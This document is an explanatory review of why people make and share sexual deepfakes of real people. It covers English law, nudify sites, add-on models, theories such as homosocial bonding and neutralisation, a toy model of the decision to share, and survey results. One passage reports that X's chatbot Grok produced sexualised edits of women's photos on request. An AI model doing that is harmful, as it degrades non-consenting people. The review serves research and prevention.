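# Why people share synthetic abuse, and which safeguards address their motives

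## What synthetic abuse is and why its sharing needs explaining

Synthetic abuse is fabricated or altered images, video or audio of a real person that someone makes or shares to degrade, sexualise or harass that person. The best-documented form is the sexual deepfake, a fabricated or altered sexual image or video of an identifiable person who did not consent to it. The target is the person depicted. The audience is whoever sees the shared fake: friends, strangers on a forum, the public and sometimes the target.

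Sexual deepfakes are a form of image-based sexual abuse, a category that also covers real intimate pictures. Two British legal scholars, McGlynn and Rackley (2017), defined it in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* as the "non-consensual creation and/or distribution of private sexual images" and counted digital manipulation as a way of creating one. They wanted to replace the phrase "revenge porn", partly because it focuses on a single motive. Vengeful former partners do share images, but McGlynn and Rackley noted that people also do it for money, for a laugh, to gain notoriety among friends, or to control, harass or blackmail. They also objected to the word "porn", which they thought had led some legislators to assume that an offender must be seeking sexual gratification. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, report that activists similarly object to "deepfake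 pornography" because the phrase wrongly suggests consent.

### Making, requesting, sharing and threatening

The abuse consists of four acts, which different people may carry out. One person posts a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version, a stranger makes it, a third person forwards it, and a fourth uses it as a threat. Research definitions tend to leave out the request, although on many forums it prompts the other acts. Ding and colleagues list creation, distribution and threats, and Döring and Le (2026), who study how people discuss sexual deepfakes online, define a perpetrator as someone who creates, distributes or threatens to share one. McGlynn and Toparlak (2025), in *The 'new voyeurism'*, found a similar gap in criminal law reform, which had concentrated on distribution and paid far less attention to creation and solicitation.

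In England and Wales, sharing synthetic abuse or threatening to share it has been an offence under the *Online Safety Act 2023* since January 2024. Making or requesting fakes of adults has been an offence under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* since February 2026.

| Act | What counts | State of mind beyond intent and lack of consent | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult | None | Six months |
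| Requesting | Asking one person or people in general, or accepting an offer; nobody need ever make the image | None | Six months |
| Sharing, basic offence | Giving or showing the image to another person by any means, or making it available | None | Six months |
| Sharing, graver offences | The same conduct | Intent to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or a purpose of sexual gratification | Two years |
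| Threatening to share | Making the threat; the image need not exist | Intent that the target, or someone who knows the target, will fear it, or recklessness about that | Two years |

(The six-month terms become 51 weeks once a separate sentencing provision takes effect.) Sharing is the only act that Parliament graded by motive, with more serious offences for those who share to hurt someone or for sexual gratification. Someone who shows a fake to friends purely to impress them commits the basic offence. A seller may face a more serious one, because the gratification can be another person's.

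McGlynn and Rackley also distinguished the primary distributor, who first releases an image, from the secondary distributors who pass it on. They accepted that people can reasonably disagree about how culpable each group is, but argued that the harm would be less significant without those who forward or host an image, because forwarding lets it go viral. People who forward a fake usually neither made it nor asked for it, so knowing why people make these images is not enough to explain why others circulate them.

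### Three kinds of tool

A nudify tool is an app, website or messaging bot that turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The user uploads the picture and presses a button, and a model on the operator's computers replaces the clothes with a prediction of the body underneath. The face is real, but the body is invented. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 such sites in July 2024 without uploading anyone's picture. Nine advertised placing the person in a sexual act as well as undressing them. Half required the pictured person's consent in their terms of service, but none tried to verify it.

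Each tool runs on an image model, and who controls that model matters most for safeguards. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter prompts, block outputs and ban accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files, run the model on a home computer, and alter it or remove its filters without oversight. Many of the nudify sites that Gibson and colleagues examined are, by their own description, built on openly released models. These sites in effect sell access to software that a more skilled person could run at home for free.

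A general image model can't reproduce the likeness of a particular private person without an add-on model, often of a type called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The maker of an add-on leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small extra file on pictures of one person, which anyone can then load alongside the original. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that this takes only about 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. They counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models for depicting identifiable people, with close to 15 million downloads since November 2022. The labels on many indicate a sexual purpose, but not all have one. People can share the add-on itself as well as the images, which lets others make any number of new images of the same person.

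### How the skill and the cost fell

People faked sexual pictures of others long before AI. Gibson and colleagues trace the practice back to faces cut from magazines and taped onto intimate photographs, which fooled few viewers and could only be made of people who had appeared in print. Photo-editing software improved the results for those with the skill to use it.

The AI period begins in December 2017, when Reddit users put women celebrities into nude images with a face-swapping model. These early programs required expertise and gave uneven results. They also needed plenty of footage of the face, which is a major reason the first targets were famous. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a period in which a few skilled producers made most of the material. An undressing app with more than 95,000 active users had appeared by 2019, but the major change came with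 the image models released from 2022 onwards. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* puts the turning point at 2023, when anyone with an internet connection and one photograph of a person could make such images. Classmates, colleagues and former partners then became as easy to target as film stars. By December 2025, X users could get sexualised edits of a woman's picture by replying to her post and tagging Grok, the platform's chatbot, so that making and posting an image took a single step.

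Prices fell as the skill needed to make these images declined. On the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied, the cheapest paid plan averaged 31 cents an image, ranging from 6 cents to a dollar. Two years later, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found typical prices of 10 to 50 cents, with one to five free images for new users. The Institute, a research organisation based in London, found 181 sites through ordinary search engines, and together they drew about 40 million unique visitors a month. Of the 163 sites that opened from the United Kingdom, two checked that users were adults.

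### The puzzle

On these figures, a fake nude of almost anyone costs less than a cup of coffee and takes minutes to make. Someone who only wants to look at one can make it privately, which is also the safest course now that making, requesting and sharing them are crimes in some countries. Yet people still post photographs of women they know and ask strangers to turn them into fake nudes. Others do so, often for free. Either people get something from sharing that they don't get from the image itself, or fewer people can make these images on their own than the figures suggest.

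There is decent evidence for the second possibility. Free images from nudify sites usually come blurred or heavily watermarked. Video is more expensive and harder to make. Cui and colleagues report that a clip from one commercial service costs about 17 times as much as a still image, and that the open video models they describe need roughly three times the graphics memory of an image model, which is more than many home computers have. They also found that a small core of active providers, the forum users who make fakes for others, sustained the anonymous request board they studied. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed some 360,000 posts and comments from two large forums and identified a distinct role it calls the educator, a user who writes guides and answers technical questions. Educators were linked to 56% of the cases in which a newcomer became a maker.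 This is a correlation, but it suggests that newcomers need the tools explained to them.

People also pay for help. One of the 20 sites studied by Gibson and colleagues charged $20 an image for work by a human "expert", about sixty times the automated price. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on a mainstream freelance site, including listings for a new service, training custom add-on models. Three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Many advertised their work for use on subscription platforms, so some customers probably wanted an invented performer rather than a fake of somebody they knew.

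Lack of skill can explain many requests, particularly those for video and elaborate scenes. It does not explain why skilled providers fill strangers' requests for free, or why the users whom Medeiros and colleagues call socialisers react to other people's images, repost them and chat. It is also a poor explanation for the many requests for plain undressing, which a website sells for cents. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined about 110,000 posts from more than 30 platforms and found requesters volunteering details that no image model needs: the target's name, her relation to the poster, and boasts about past sexual contact. One requester wanted a fake to "leak" into a woman's group chat while she was in distress, so the image was useful only if others saw it.

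Researchers cannot tell from posts how many people make fakes and never share them, so estimating that number requires surveys. The question of why people share concerns only the makers who do.

### Candidate motives, and why they matter for safeguards

Several motives could explain the sharing. It may bring sexual gratification if the sharer finds it arousing that others see the target or hopes to receive images in return. Trading images can also confirm that someone belongs to a group, which researchers call homosocial bonding when it happens among men. Status comes from praise, and some providers told fellow users that they made fakes for the validation. Amusement, the "laugh" on McGlynn and Rackley's list, depends on having others to share it with. Harm to the target can be the whole aim, and the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz, herself a target, argued that the deeper purpose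 of these images is to "humiliate, shame, and objectify women". Threatening to share images can give someone control over the target, forcing silence, obedience or payment before anyone has seen a picture. Money comes from selling images or from steering customers to nudify sites, some of which pay affiliates between a quarter and half of the revenue.

The motive matters because a safeguard works by taking away something the person wants or making it harder to get. If an image model refuses to undress the person in a photograph, a teenager acting on impulse may well give up, while someone bent on ruining a former partner has reason to find another tool. Cutting off card payments hurts a provider who works for money but has little effect on one who works for praise. Fast removal of posts deprives a status-seeker of viewers, but it comes too late to stop someone who only needed the target,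 or the target's employer, to look once. A warning that the image will cause real suffering might stop a boy who thinks of it as a joke, but someone who wants that suffering will take it as confirmation that the plan will work.

Some measures apply regardless of motive. *Purported intimate image generators*, a section of the United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026, adds an offence of making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images. The case for this approach is strongest if people are still held back mainly by a lack of skill or access. If they want an audience, restricting tools makes each fake harder to produce but doesn't reduce the demand for it.

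### Why the research concerns women and girls

Nearly everything known about these motives comes from research on sexual images of women and girls, mainly because they are the usual targets. Of the about 2,000 person-specific models that Hawkins and colleagues examined closely, 96% depicted women. Nineteen of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied specialised in undressing women, and the 2019 undressing app could not produce images of men because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. Döring and Le add that the same fabrication does more damage to a woman because it triggers existing habits of shaming women for their sexuality. Law and funding have followed this pattern, with much of the research falling under violence against women and the newest offences applying to intimate images.

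That focus leaves gaps. Men and boys appear in the data too rarely for anyone to say whether people share fakes of them for the same reasons. Few studies cover audio. Döring and Le point out that many sexual deepfakes also victimise pornography performers, whose bodies makers use without permission and whose views researchers have seldom sought. Degrading images without nudity would generally fall outside the English offences on intimate images, and outside most of the datasets too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue recorded a request to put a woman in a niqab, and noted press reports of other requests asking Grok to make a woman fat or to show her as a corpse in a morgue. Such requests are hard to explain with any theory that starts from sexual desire. The Social Science Research Council, an American research body, treats image-based sexual abuse as one part of a broader image-based abuse,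 which can include footage of a private conversation at a doctor's office. The Institute also could not monitor closed groups or encrypted chats, where the audience is more likely to consist of people who know the target.

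## Theories of what sharing gives the sharer

Most theories that might explain why people share synthetic abuse predate tools that can fake a nude in seconds. Some come from studies of violence by boyfriends, others from work on juvenile crime, men's friendships or online mobs. They differ on whom the sharer wants to reach and what the sharer gets in return, so they lead to different predictions about what happens once a fake costs almost nothing to make. Applying them to fakes involves some guesswork, because much of the evidence behind them concerns physical abuse or real intimate photographs.

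### Friends who support abuse

Male peer support theory began as an explanation of why some male students abuse the women they date. In *Woman Abuse in Dating Relationships*, DeKeseredy (1988) proposed that dating is stressful, that stressed men turn to male friends, and that the friends' response makes abuse more or less likely. Questionnaires from 333 male undergraduates at four Canadian universities gave the model some support. Men who reported more stress also reported more abuse, and their friends' advice appeared to matter. But the sample was limited to students who attended certain classes, and a one-off survey can't show whether friends encourage abuse or abusive men choose like-minded friends.

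Flynn, Powell and colleagues list several forms of support described in later versions of the theory in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*: socialising that reinforces abusive attitudes, advice that encourages abuse, attachment to friends with a history of it, and pressure to conform. DeKeseredy and Schwartz extended the theory to intimate images in *Thinking Sociologically About Image-Based Sexual Abuse*. They argued that theories that ignore gender cannot adequately explain abuse that current and former male partners so often commit against women.

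On this account, a man shares with his friends, who reassure him that what he did was normal and that the woman deserved it. Easy-to-use tools remove a practical obstacle but don't change what his friends think. This theory therefore predicts that sharing will be concentrated among men whose friends already approve of abusing women, and that other men will seldom share, however easy the tools become. Forums complicate this prediction because a man whose friends would be appalled can find hundreds of strangers there who approve.

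### Bonding and rank among men

The theory of homosocial bonding can explain sharing by men who have no grievance against a particular woman. Bird's *Welcome to the men's club* (1996) argued that heterosexual men, when they socialise together, hold each other to a standard of emotional detachment, competition and treating women as sexual objects, even when some of them privately have a different idea of masculinity. A man who doesn't much like a degrading picture might therefore share it because he thinks his friends expect him to, and they might laugh because they think the others expect it.

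Men can use men-only chats to seek closeness with other men or rank among them. In *'We're respectful boys … we're not misogynistic!'*, O'Rourke and Haslop (2024) call the first horizontal homosociality and the second vertical homosociality. The 40 heterosexual men they interviewed in the United Kingdom, aged 18 to 25, used the chats for both. They sought status partly by sharing women's and girls' nudes without consent. Sharing can also protect a man's standing. Earlier research that O'Rourke and Haslop review found that young men who stay out of such behaviour or object to it risk homophobic taunts.

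The *DCU Online Abuse Report* (2022), from Dublin City University's Anti-Bullying Centre, describes similar pressure on teenagers. Boys may feel pushed to solicit and share images of girls because this can bring "sexual capital", confirm that they are heterosexual and create bonds with other boys. Strangers can bond this way too. In *Doing gender*, Henry, Vowles and Beard (2026) studied 47 websites and concluded that sharing non-consensual images gave users social capital and held their groups together.

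Much of this work concerns real images. A real nude of a classmate implies that she sent it to the boy who shares it or undressed in front of him. A fake shows only that he had her photograph, so it will probably bring him little sexual capital unless he passes it off as real. It can still give a group of friends a shared joke and a secret. If bonding is the main motive, we would expect male friends to share fakes as entertainment, prefer targets they all know, and care little about the quality of the picture.

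### Status and signalling

Sharers may also want approval from people they do not want to befriend. Flynn and colleagues cite research on American adults who had shared real intimate images, some of whom said they did it "for the upvotes".

Signalling theory, which economists and biologists use to explain displays that take effort or resources, helps narrow down which acts earn regard. A display is informative about someone only if people who lack the quality it shows would struggle to copy it. A convincing face swap was evidence of skill and patience in 2018, but a picture that a website produces for a few cents is not. If providers share to show skill, they should lose interest as the tools improve, or move on to work that is still difficult, such as video.

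Other displays are still difficult or risky. Photographs from a private account show that the sharer has access to the target. Breaking the law in front of others shows daring and trust, because any of them could report it. Harsher penalties could therefore backfire in groups that admire defiance, since greater risk makes the display more impressive. A penalty would still deter members if the fear it caused outweighed the prestige it added.

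### Harassment on behalf of a group

In networked harassment, many people connected through social media attack one person. According to the theory of morally motivated networked harassment, the attack begins when someone accuses the target of violating a group's values and an account with a large following amplifies the accusation. Outraged followers then send abuse to show loyalty to the group and its values. The target often withdraws or stops speaking about the subject, so the group enforces its norms on someone who never accepted them.

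The accusation doesn't have to be true. Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist critic of video games, described in a 2014 talk how her detractors had turned her into a "folk demon" by spreading falsehoods about her. These included fabricated pictures and social media posts.

A harasser of this kind wants the abuse to be seen by both the group, whose approval is the reward, and the target, who has to see it for it to hurt. Harassers also tend to target a woman's gender whatever the dispute is about, so a sexual deepfake can be used in any dispute. When fakes are easy to make, hundreds of followers can each send an image instead of an insult. The images don't need to look real, because even an obvious fake can degrade the target.

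The evidence for this theory comes from people who experienced harassment and from platform staff. Attempts to recruit harassers failed, so the claim that they feel justified is an inference. The theory also fits poorly with a former partner who acts alone and wants to cause harm without seeking a crowd's approval.

### How people set guilt aside

Rewards are only part of the explanation, because most people who share abuse presumably know that others would condemn it. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, addressed this problem in juvenile crime. They argued that young offenders do not simply hold the opposite values to everyone else, since many felt guilt or shame, admired honest people and distinguished sharply between people they could attack and people they could not. Instead, young people learn excuses that work like unofficial legal defences, of which Sykes and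 Matza identified five. The right-hand column below applies each excuse to fakes, using invented examples.

| Technique | The excuse | How it might apply to a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | It was outside my control | The app made it, or it was already going round |
| Denial of injury | Nobody was really hurt | It isn't her body |
| Denial of the victim | The person deserved it | She ended the relationship |
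| Condemnation of the condemners | My critics are hypocrites | They all watch pornography themselves |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | My friends came first | A friend asked me for it |

Sykes and Matza added that offenders are less aware of a victim who is absent, unknown or abstract. Someone who reposts a stranger's picture on a forum is in this position.

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed a related theory of moral disengagement. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) argues that people restrain themselves through self-sanctions, which work only when activated and which people can selectively switch off. *Selective Moral Disengagement* (Bandura, 2002) describes how people redescribe the act in harmless language, compare it with something worse, spread the responsibility, play down the damage, or dehumanise and blame the victim. Responsibility spreads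 easily when one person requests a fake, another makes it and 40 more forward it.

The only reward either theory identifies is that the sharer keeps his good opinion of himself. His audience helps him excuse what he did, because friends who laugh at a fake make it easier for him to believe that nobody was hurt. Tools that make fakes easily should also help him excuse it, because an image that took one tap is easier to dismiss as trivial.

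Discrediting an excuse in advance can prevent abuse only if people use the excuse before they act, not just after they are caught. Sykes and Matza proposed that excuses come before the act and make it possible, though they described the research at the time as scattered and fragmentary. Pina, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Image Based Sexual Abuse proclivity and victim blaming*, studied moral disengagement in relation to people's inclination to commit such abuse, and Flynn and colleagues looked for similar justifications in interviews with perpetrators.

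### A model of the choice to share or keep

A simple model can combine these theories. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose someone already has a fake and is deciding whether to share it or keep it. Four things matter:

- **R**, the regard that the sharer expects from the audience;
- **H**, the value to the sharer of the harm to the target, which is negative for someone who would regret it;
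- **P**, payment, in money or in other images;
- **S**, the sanction the sharer expects from sharing: each possible punishment weighted by its likelihood, plus guilt.

The sharer has already spent the time and money that the fake cost, and can look at it privately in either case. Neither affects the decision, so sharing pays when

R + H + P > S

Peer support, bonding and signalling all work mainly through R. Networked harassment combines R with H, and neutralisation lowers the guilt in S. Arousal at the thought of others looking has no separate term, but it can count towards R because it also depends on an audience. One person might want to make his friends laugh, another might want to hurt the target, and a third might sell fakes.

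| | R | H | P | R + H + P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-group joker | 6 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Shares |
| Harasser | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 4 | Shares |
| Seller | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 3 | Shares |

The next table introduces one safeguard at a time. Each cell compares the new total with the new sanction.

| Safeguard | Term it changes | Joker | Harasser | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audience stops admiring fakes | R falls to 0 | −1 against 2: keeps | 8 against 4: shares | 7 against 3: shares |
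| A platform removes public posts before anyone who knows the target sees them | H falls to 0 for the harasser | 5 against 2: shares, in a private chat | 1 against 4: keeps | 8 against 3: shares, with a stranger |
| Payment firms refuse the business | P falls to 0 | 5 against 2: shares | 9 against 4: shares | 1 against 3: keeps |
| Punishment becomes more likely | S rises by 4 | 5 against 6: keeps | 9 against 8: shares | 8 against 7: shares |
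| A warning describes the target's suffering | H falls by 4 for the joker and 2 for the seller, and rises by 1 for the harasser | 1 against 2: keeps | 10 against 4: shares | 6 against 3: shares |

Different numbers would change many of these results. A large enough penalty would stop all three, for example.

Restrictions on image models and nudify tools are missing from the table because they change none of the four terms. They affect whether a fake exists to be shared. Once a fake is circulating, everyone who receives it faces the same choice of whether to share it. They have put no money or effort into it, and they probably feel less guilt because somebody else made it.

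### What cheap making changes

The cost of making a fake does not appear in the condition for sharing, so cheaper tools do not by themselves make anyone readier to share a fake they already have. They affect the earlier decision to make one. Someone who thinks ahead will make a fake when

V + G > C

where V is its value for private viewing, C is the cost of making it, and G is the net gain from sharing it, or zero if keeping it would be better. In the worked example G is 3 for the joker and 5 for the harasser and the seller. Suppose none of them wants the image for private viewing. If making it costs 4, the harasser and the seller go ahead and the joker doesn't bother. If it costs almost nothing, all three make one and share it.

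As synthetic abuse becomes easier to make, it attracts people with weak motives, and also people with strong motives who previously lacked the skill, such as some harassers. Adding back a small obstacle might deter someone who makes it as a joke, but not a harasser. Other newcomers are merely curious. They make an image, look at it and tell nobody. Because of them, the proportion of makers who share could fall while the number of shared fakes rises.

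Easier production can also reduce R. Suppose a provider on a forum receives 6 points of regard, 5 of them for technical skill, and expects a sanction of 2. Once any member can produce the same picture, the regard falls to 1, which is less than the expected sanction, so the provider no longer gains by sharing. Regard for being funny, generous or daring should remain, so the overall effect depends on what audiences praise. Researchers have begun to measure this on request boards.

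### The rival account

People may share fakes simply because others want them and cannot or will not make their own. A request board would then work as a service, where one person asks for a fake and another makes it and shares it to deliver it.

Willingness to make fakes could matter as much as skill. Some people may not want to give a nudify site their card details, or may feel that asking for a fake is less serious than making one. Flynn and colleagues cite a survey of Americans by Brigham and colleagues in which most respondents found it unacceptable to create sexual deepfakes but were more accepting of searching for and viewing them. People with that attitude might view fakes even if they were unwilling to make them.

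Unpaid providers are still hard to explain on this account unless they get thanks or other images in return, which are R and P again. The account also doesn't explain the joker, whose friends never asked for a picture. But if it is right about most requesters, they have little interest in belonging to a forum, and better controls on tools would send more people to the boards.

How providers deliver the images could help separate the explanations. Someone who only wants a picture should be happy to accept it in a private message, which is also safer, while a provider who wants praise needs an open thread. Trends over time are harder to interpret. Requests should fall as tools get easier to use if requesters lack the skill to make the images themselves, but could continue at the same rate if they are simply unwilling to, even when the tools need no skill.

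### Predictions that evidence could test

1. **Peer support.** People who share fakes have friends or online contacts who approve of such abuse, and the approval comes before the first share. The theory is in trouble if sharers have no more approving contacts than other people, or find them only afterwards.
2. **Homosocial bonding.** All-male groups share more than mixed groups, react most to targets they know, and punish members who object. Many members also privately dislike the images. Similar sharing in mixed groups would count against the theory.
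3. **Signalling skill.** Praise for simple undressing declines as tools improve, and skilled providers leave or turn to harder work. Steady praise for images that anyone could make would suggest that audiences reward something else.
4. **Networked harassment.** Fakes arrive in bursts after a prominent account criticises the target, and people post them where the target will see them. They continue even when everyone knows they are fake. A steady flow with no preceding accusation would point to another motive.
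5. **Neutralisation.** People accept an excuse before they share, and discrediting that excuse reduces sharing. If excuses appear only after someone is caught, they do not cause the behaviour.
6. **Lack of skill.** Requests fall as tools become easier, and those that remain are for difficult work. Requesters accept private delivery and leave once they have the image. Many requests from people who already make fakes would be strong evidence against this explanation.
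7. **Cheap making.** The number of makers grows faster than the number of sharers, because many newcomers are only curious. If nearly all newcomers share, people probably make fakes for an audience from the start.
8. **Safeguards.** Obstacles to making fakes deter casual users more than committed ones, and payment bans reduce selling but leave harassment largely unchanged. If every kind of sharing falls equally after a payment ban, either the motives overlap more than the model assumes or the ban also made fakes harder to produce.

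## Surveys of people who have made or shared sexual deepfakes

Researchers can use anonymous surveys to reach people who make a sexual deepfake but never share it, and to ask people directly why they made or shared one. But the results vary greatly with the wording of the questions, and the best figures on motives come from a few hundred people at most.

### How many people admit to it

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, which the polling firm YouGov ran in May and June 2023. Overall, 1.8% said they had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake pornographic video of someone. The rate ranged from 0.3% in Belgium to 2.6% in the United States. The figure covers only videos, so it leaves out anyone who had used a nudify tool to fake a photograph.

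Umbach, a researcher at Google, and a partly different team later surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about both photographs and videos for *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (2026). *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2% had made, shared or threatened to share an AI-generated sexual image of another adult without permission. Separately, 1.4% reported doing so with images that someone had altered without AI.

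The rates for the individual countries were 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. About 2,400 people took part in each country, so a simple average would be 4.1%, not 3.2%. The researchers probably weighted the overall figure by population, as Umbach and colleagues had done in the ten-country survey. The three countries have roughly 55, 21 and 265 million adults, which gives

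(55 × 6.1 + 21 × 3.5 + 265 × 2.6) ÷ 341 ≈ 3.2

The headline rate therefore mainly reflects the American answers, and the British rate is nearly twice as high.

The rise from 1.8% to 3.2% doesn't show growth, because the later survey covered countries chosen for evidence of heavy traffic to deepfake pornography and also counted still images. The American rate was 2.6% in both surveys, even though the broader definition should have raised it. Different companies recruited the respondents, which may explain some of this.

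Much higher figures come from Spain. *AI altered explicit imagery abuse* (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,210 people aged 16 to 29, whom a panel company surveyed in June and July 2024. It found that 11.8% said they had made fake intimate or sexual content of someone they knew, and 12.6% said they had shared such content. The respondents' youth probably explains part of the difference. The questions also explain some of it. Neither, as published, mentions consent, so a couple who faked a picture together for fun could truthfully have answered yes.

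An older survey gives a baseline for intimate images of every kind. In 2022, Powell, Scott and colleagues, in *Perpetration of image-based sexual abuse*, reported that 17.5% of 6,109 people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand had at some point taken or made an intimate image without consent, shared one or threatened to. (Their discussion section puts this at one in three, but their own counts give 17.5%.)

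| Survey | What counted | Made | Shared | Threatened to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and colleagues | Any intimate image | 15.8% (taken or made) | 10.6% | 8.8% |
| Umbach and colleagues, ten countries | Deepfake videos | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido | Fake intimate content of people the respondent knew | 11.8% | 12.6% | Not asked |

Both of Umbach's surveys covered only what respondents had done since turning 18. The Spanish survey includes 358 people aged 16 to 19, of whom 6% (about 21) had made a fake and 9% (about 32) had shared one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that older teenagers are more likely to share fakes than to make them.

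### How many makers keep the image

In the ten-country survey, 1.0% of respondents had made a deepfake and 0.7% had shared one. Even if every sharer was also a maker, about three in ten makers had not shared one.

The Spanish data allow a closer estimate. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido do not say how many respondents did both, but they give a contingency coefficient, a measure of how closely two answers go together, of 0.432. If they calculated it from simple yes-or-no answers, it converts into an ordinary correlation, φ:

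φ² = 0.432² ÷ (1 − 0.432²) ≈ 0.23, so φ ≈ 0.48

The proportion who did both is then the overlap expected by chance plus the part due to the correlation:

0.118 × 0.126 + 0.48 × √(0.118 × 0.882 × 0.126 × 0.874) ≈ 0.066

About 80 people had done both, or 56% of the 143 makers and 53% of the 152 sharers. By this estimate, more than four in ten makers had never shared a fake, so much of the making can be explained without an audience. Nearly half of the sharers had never made one, so an image model's refusal could have stopped them only by preventing someone else from making the fake.

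In the ten-country survey, as many people had threatened to share a deepfake as had made one, and more had threatened to share one than had actually shared one. In the later survey, 0.3% of respondents had threatened someone with altered images that did not exist.

### People who only look

In the three-country survey, 18% of respondents had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, nearly six times the proportion who had made, shared or threatened to share one. Viewing was much more common among men (29%) than women (8%). The most common reason for viewing was curiosity, followed by sexual gratification and amusement.

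The ten-country survey found much lower rates: 6.2% of respondents had viewed deepfake pornography of celebrities, and 2.9% had viewed deepfake pornography of ordinary people. But Umbach and colleagues asked only the 28.1% of respondents who already knew at least a little about the subject. Of those, about 22% had viewed celebrity deepfakes, so much of the apparent rise since 2023 may come from later surveys asking everyone.

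Hedrih reports that male viewers were more likely to feel amused or aroused, while female viewers were far more likely to feel empathy for the person depicted and disgust at whoever made the image. A man who posts a fake in an all-male chat therefore has a better chance of getting a laugh than one who posts it in a mixed group, as the theory of homosocial bonding predicts. However, the respondents described their private reactions, and some might react differently in front of friends.

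### Who makes and who shares

G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of having made or shared a fake are twice those in the comparison group, and a ratio of 0.5 means they are half as high.

| Comparison | Making | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
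| Men with women | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| Aged 20–24 with 16–19 | 2.70 | No clear difference |
| Aged 25–29 with 16–19 | 2.63 | No clear difference |
| Post-compulsory with compulsory schooling only | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Higher education with compulsory schooling only | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Non-heterosexual with heterosexual | 1.76 | 3.28 |
| Right-wing with left-wing | No clear difference | 1.79 |

The age result contradicted the researchers' hypothesis that teenagers would make the most fakes. Age and education are hard to separate in this sample, since few people aged 16 to 19 could have finished higher education. Teenagers may also have been more reluctant to admit making fakes.

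The higher odds associated with sexual orientation in the Spanish models may partly reflect how much of people's intimate life takes place online. Powell and colleagues found that orientation stopped predicting abuse once they accounted for other factors, including whether people dated online or took sexual pictures of themselves. The Spanish models include neither of those habits.

None of these characteristics identifies likely perpetrators well. On a common measure of how much a model explains, which runs from 0 to 1, the model of who makes deepfakes scored 0.06 and the model of who shares them scored 0.10. Gender matters less than research on forums would suggest. Among men, 14% said they had made a fake, compared with 10% of women. In the ten-country survey, 1.5% of men and 0.6% of women said they had made one. For sharing, the figures were 0.9% and 0.5%, a difference small enough to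 be chance.

Powell and colleagues found that having been a victim was a stronger predictor. Respondents whose intimate images someone else had distributed had two and a half times the odds of committing such abuse themselves. Some may have been retaliating, but the researchers could not tell whether respondents had been victims or perpetrators first.

None of these models includes what friends think, although male peer support theory makes it the main cause. The Spanish questionnaire came close to testing this. Respondents could say that they had made a fake, that they had seen someone in their circle make one, or neither. They could choose only one answer, so a maker could not report that his friends made them too.

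### The reasons people give

In the three-country survey, makers most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Sharers most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Less often, respondents said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation (22% of makers and 26% of sharers) or did it for money (12% of makers and 20% of sharers). The most common targets were current or former sexual partners.

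Showing off requires an audience, so its place near the top of the makers' list suggests that many of them had one in mind before they made the image. Those who were experimenting may have had no plans for it. In the previous section's model, jokes and showing off both belong to R, the regard of an audience. H, the harm to the target, was part of the motive for about a quarter of sharers.

These percentages come from few people. The country rates imply about 146 perpetrators in the United Kingdom, 84 in Australia and 62 in the United States, or roughly 290 in total, and not all of them shared anything. If half did, the margin of error on the 26% would be about 7 percentage points either way. The difference between makers and sharers in wanting to ruin a reputation is well within that margin, and the difference over money is about equal to it. If the researchers weighted the motives by population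 too, about 60 Americans account for most of the result.

The Spanish survey offers at most indirect support. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido conclude that making is more playful and sharing more closely tied to profit and hostility, but they base this on two questions, neither of which asked people why they had made or shared a particular fake. One asked respondents why they thought people in general make such content with AI. The other asked about their own motives, but for any of several kinds of online sexual abuse.

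The researchers also looked for answers that tended to go together. People who said they were seeking attention or trolling also tended to say they were flirting, while not having thought about the consequences formed a separate pattern. The second pattern matters for safeguards because someone who acts without thinking might stop at a warning or a short delay. But this analysis doesn't show how many people gave each answer, so the survey can't be used to estimate how many acted without thinking.

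### Fakes compared with real images

In 2023, most people who threatened to share intimate images did not use deepfake videos. *Sextortion* (Henry, 2024) drew on the same ten-country sample and found that 4.8% of respondents had threatened to share an intimate image of some kind, but only 1.0% had done so with a deepfake.

People give similar reasons for sharing real intimate images. Culture Reframed's *Identifying drivers of nonconsensual intimate image sharing* summarises a research synthesis in which male perpetrators more often reported showing off, and female perpetrators more often reported teasing, malice or revenge. Showing off and teasing closely resemble the leading answers about deepfakes. Deepfakes add the motive of experimenting with technology, which forwarding a real photograph doesn't involve. That motive ought to weaken as the tools become familiar, unless each new capability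 makes people curious again.

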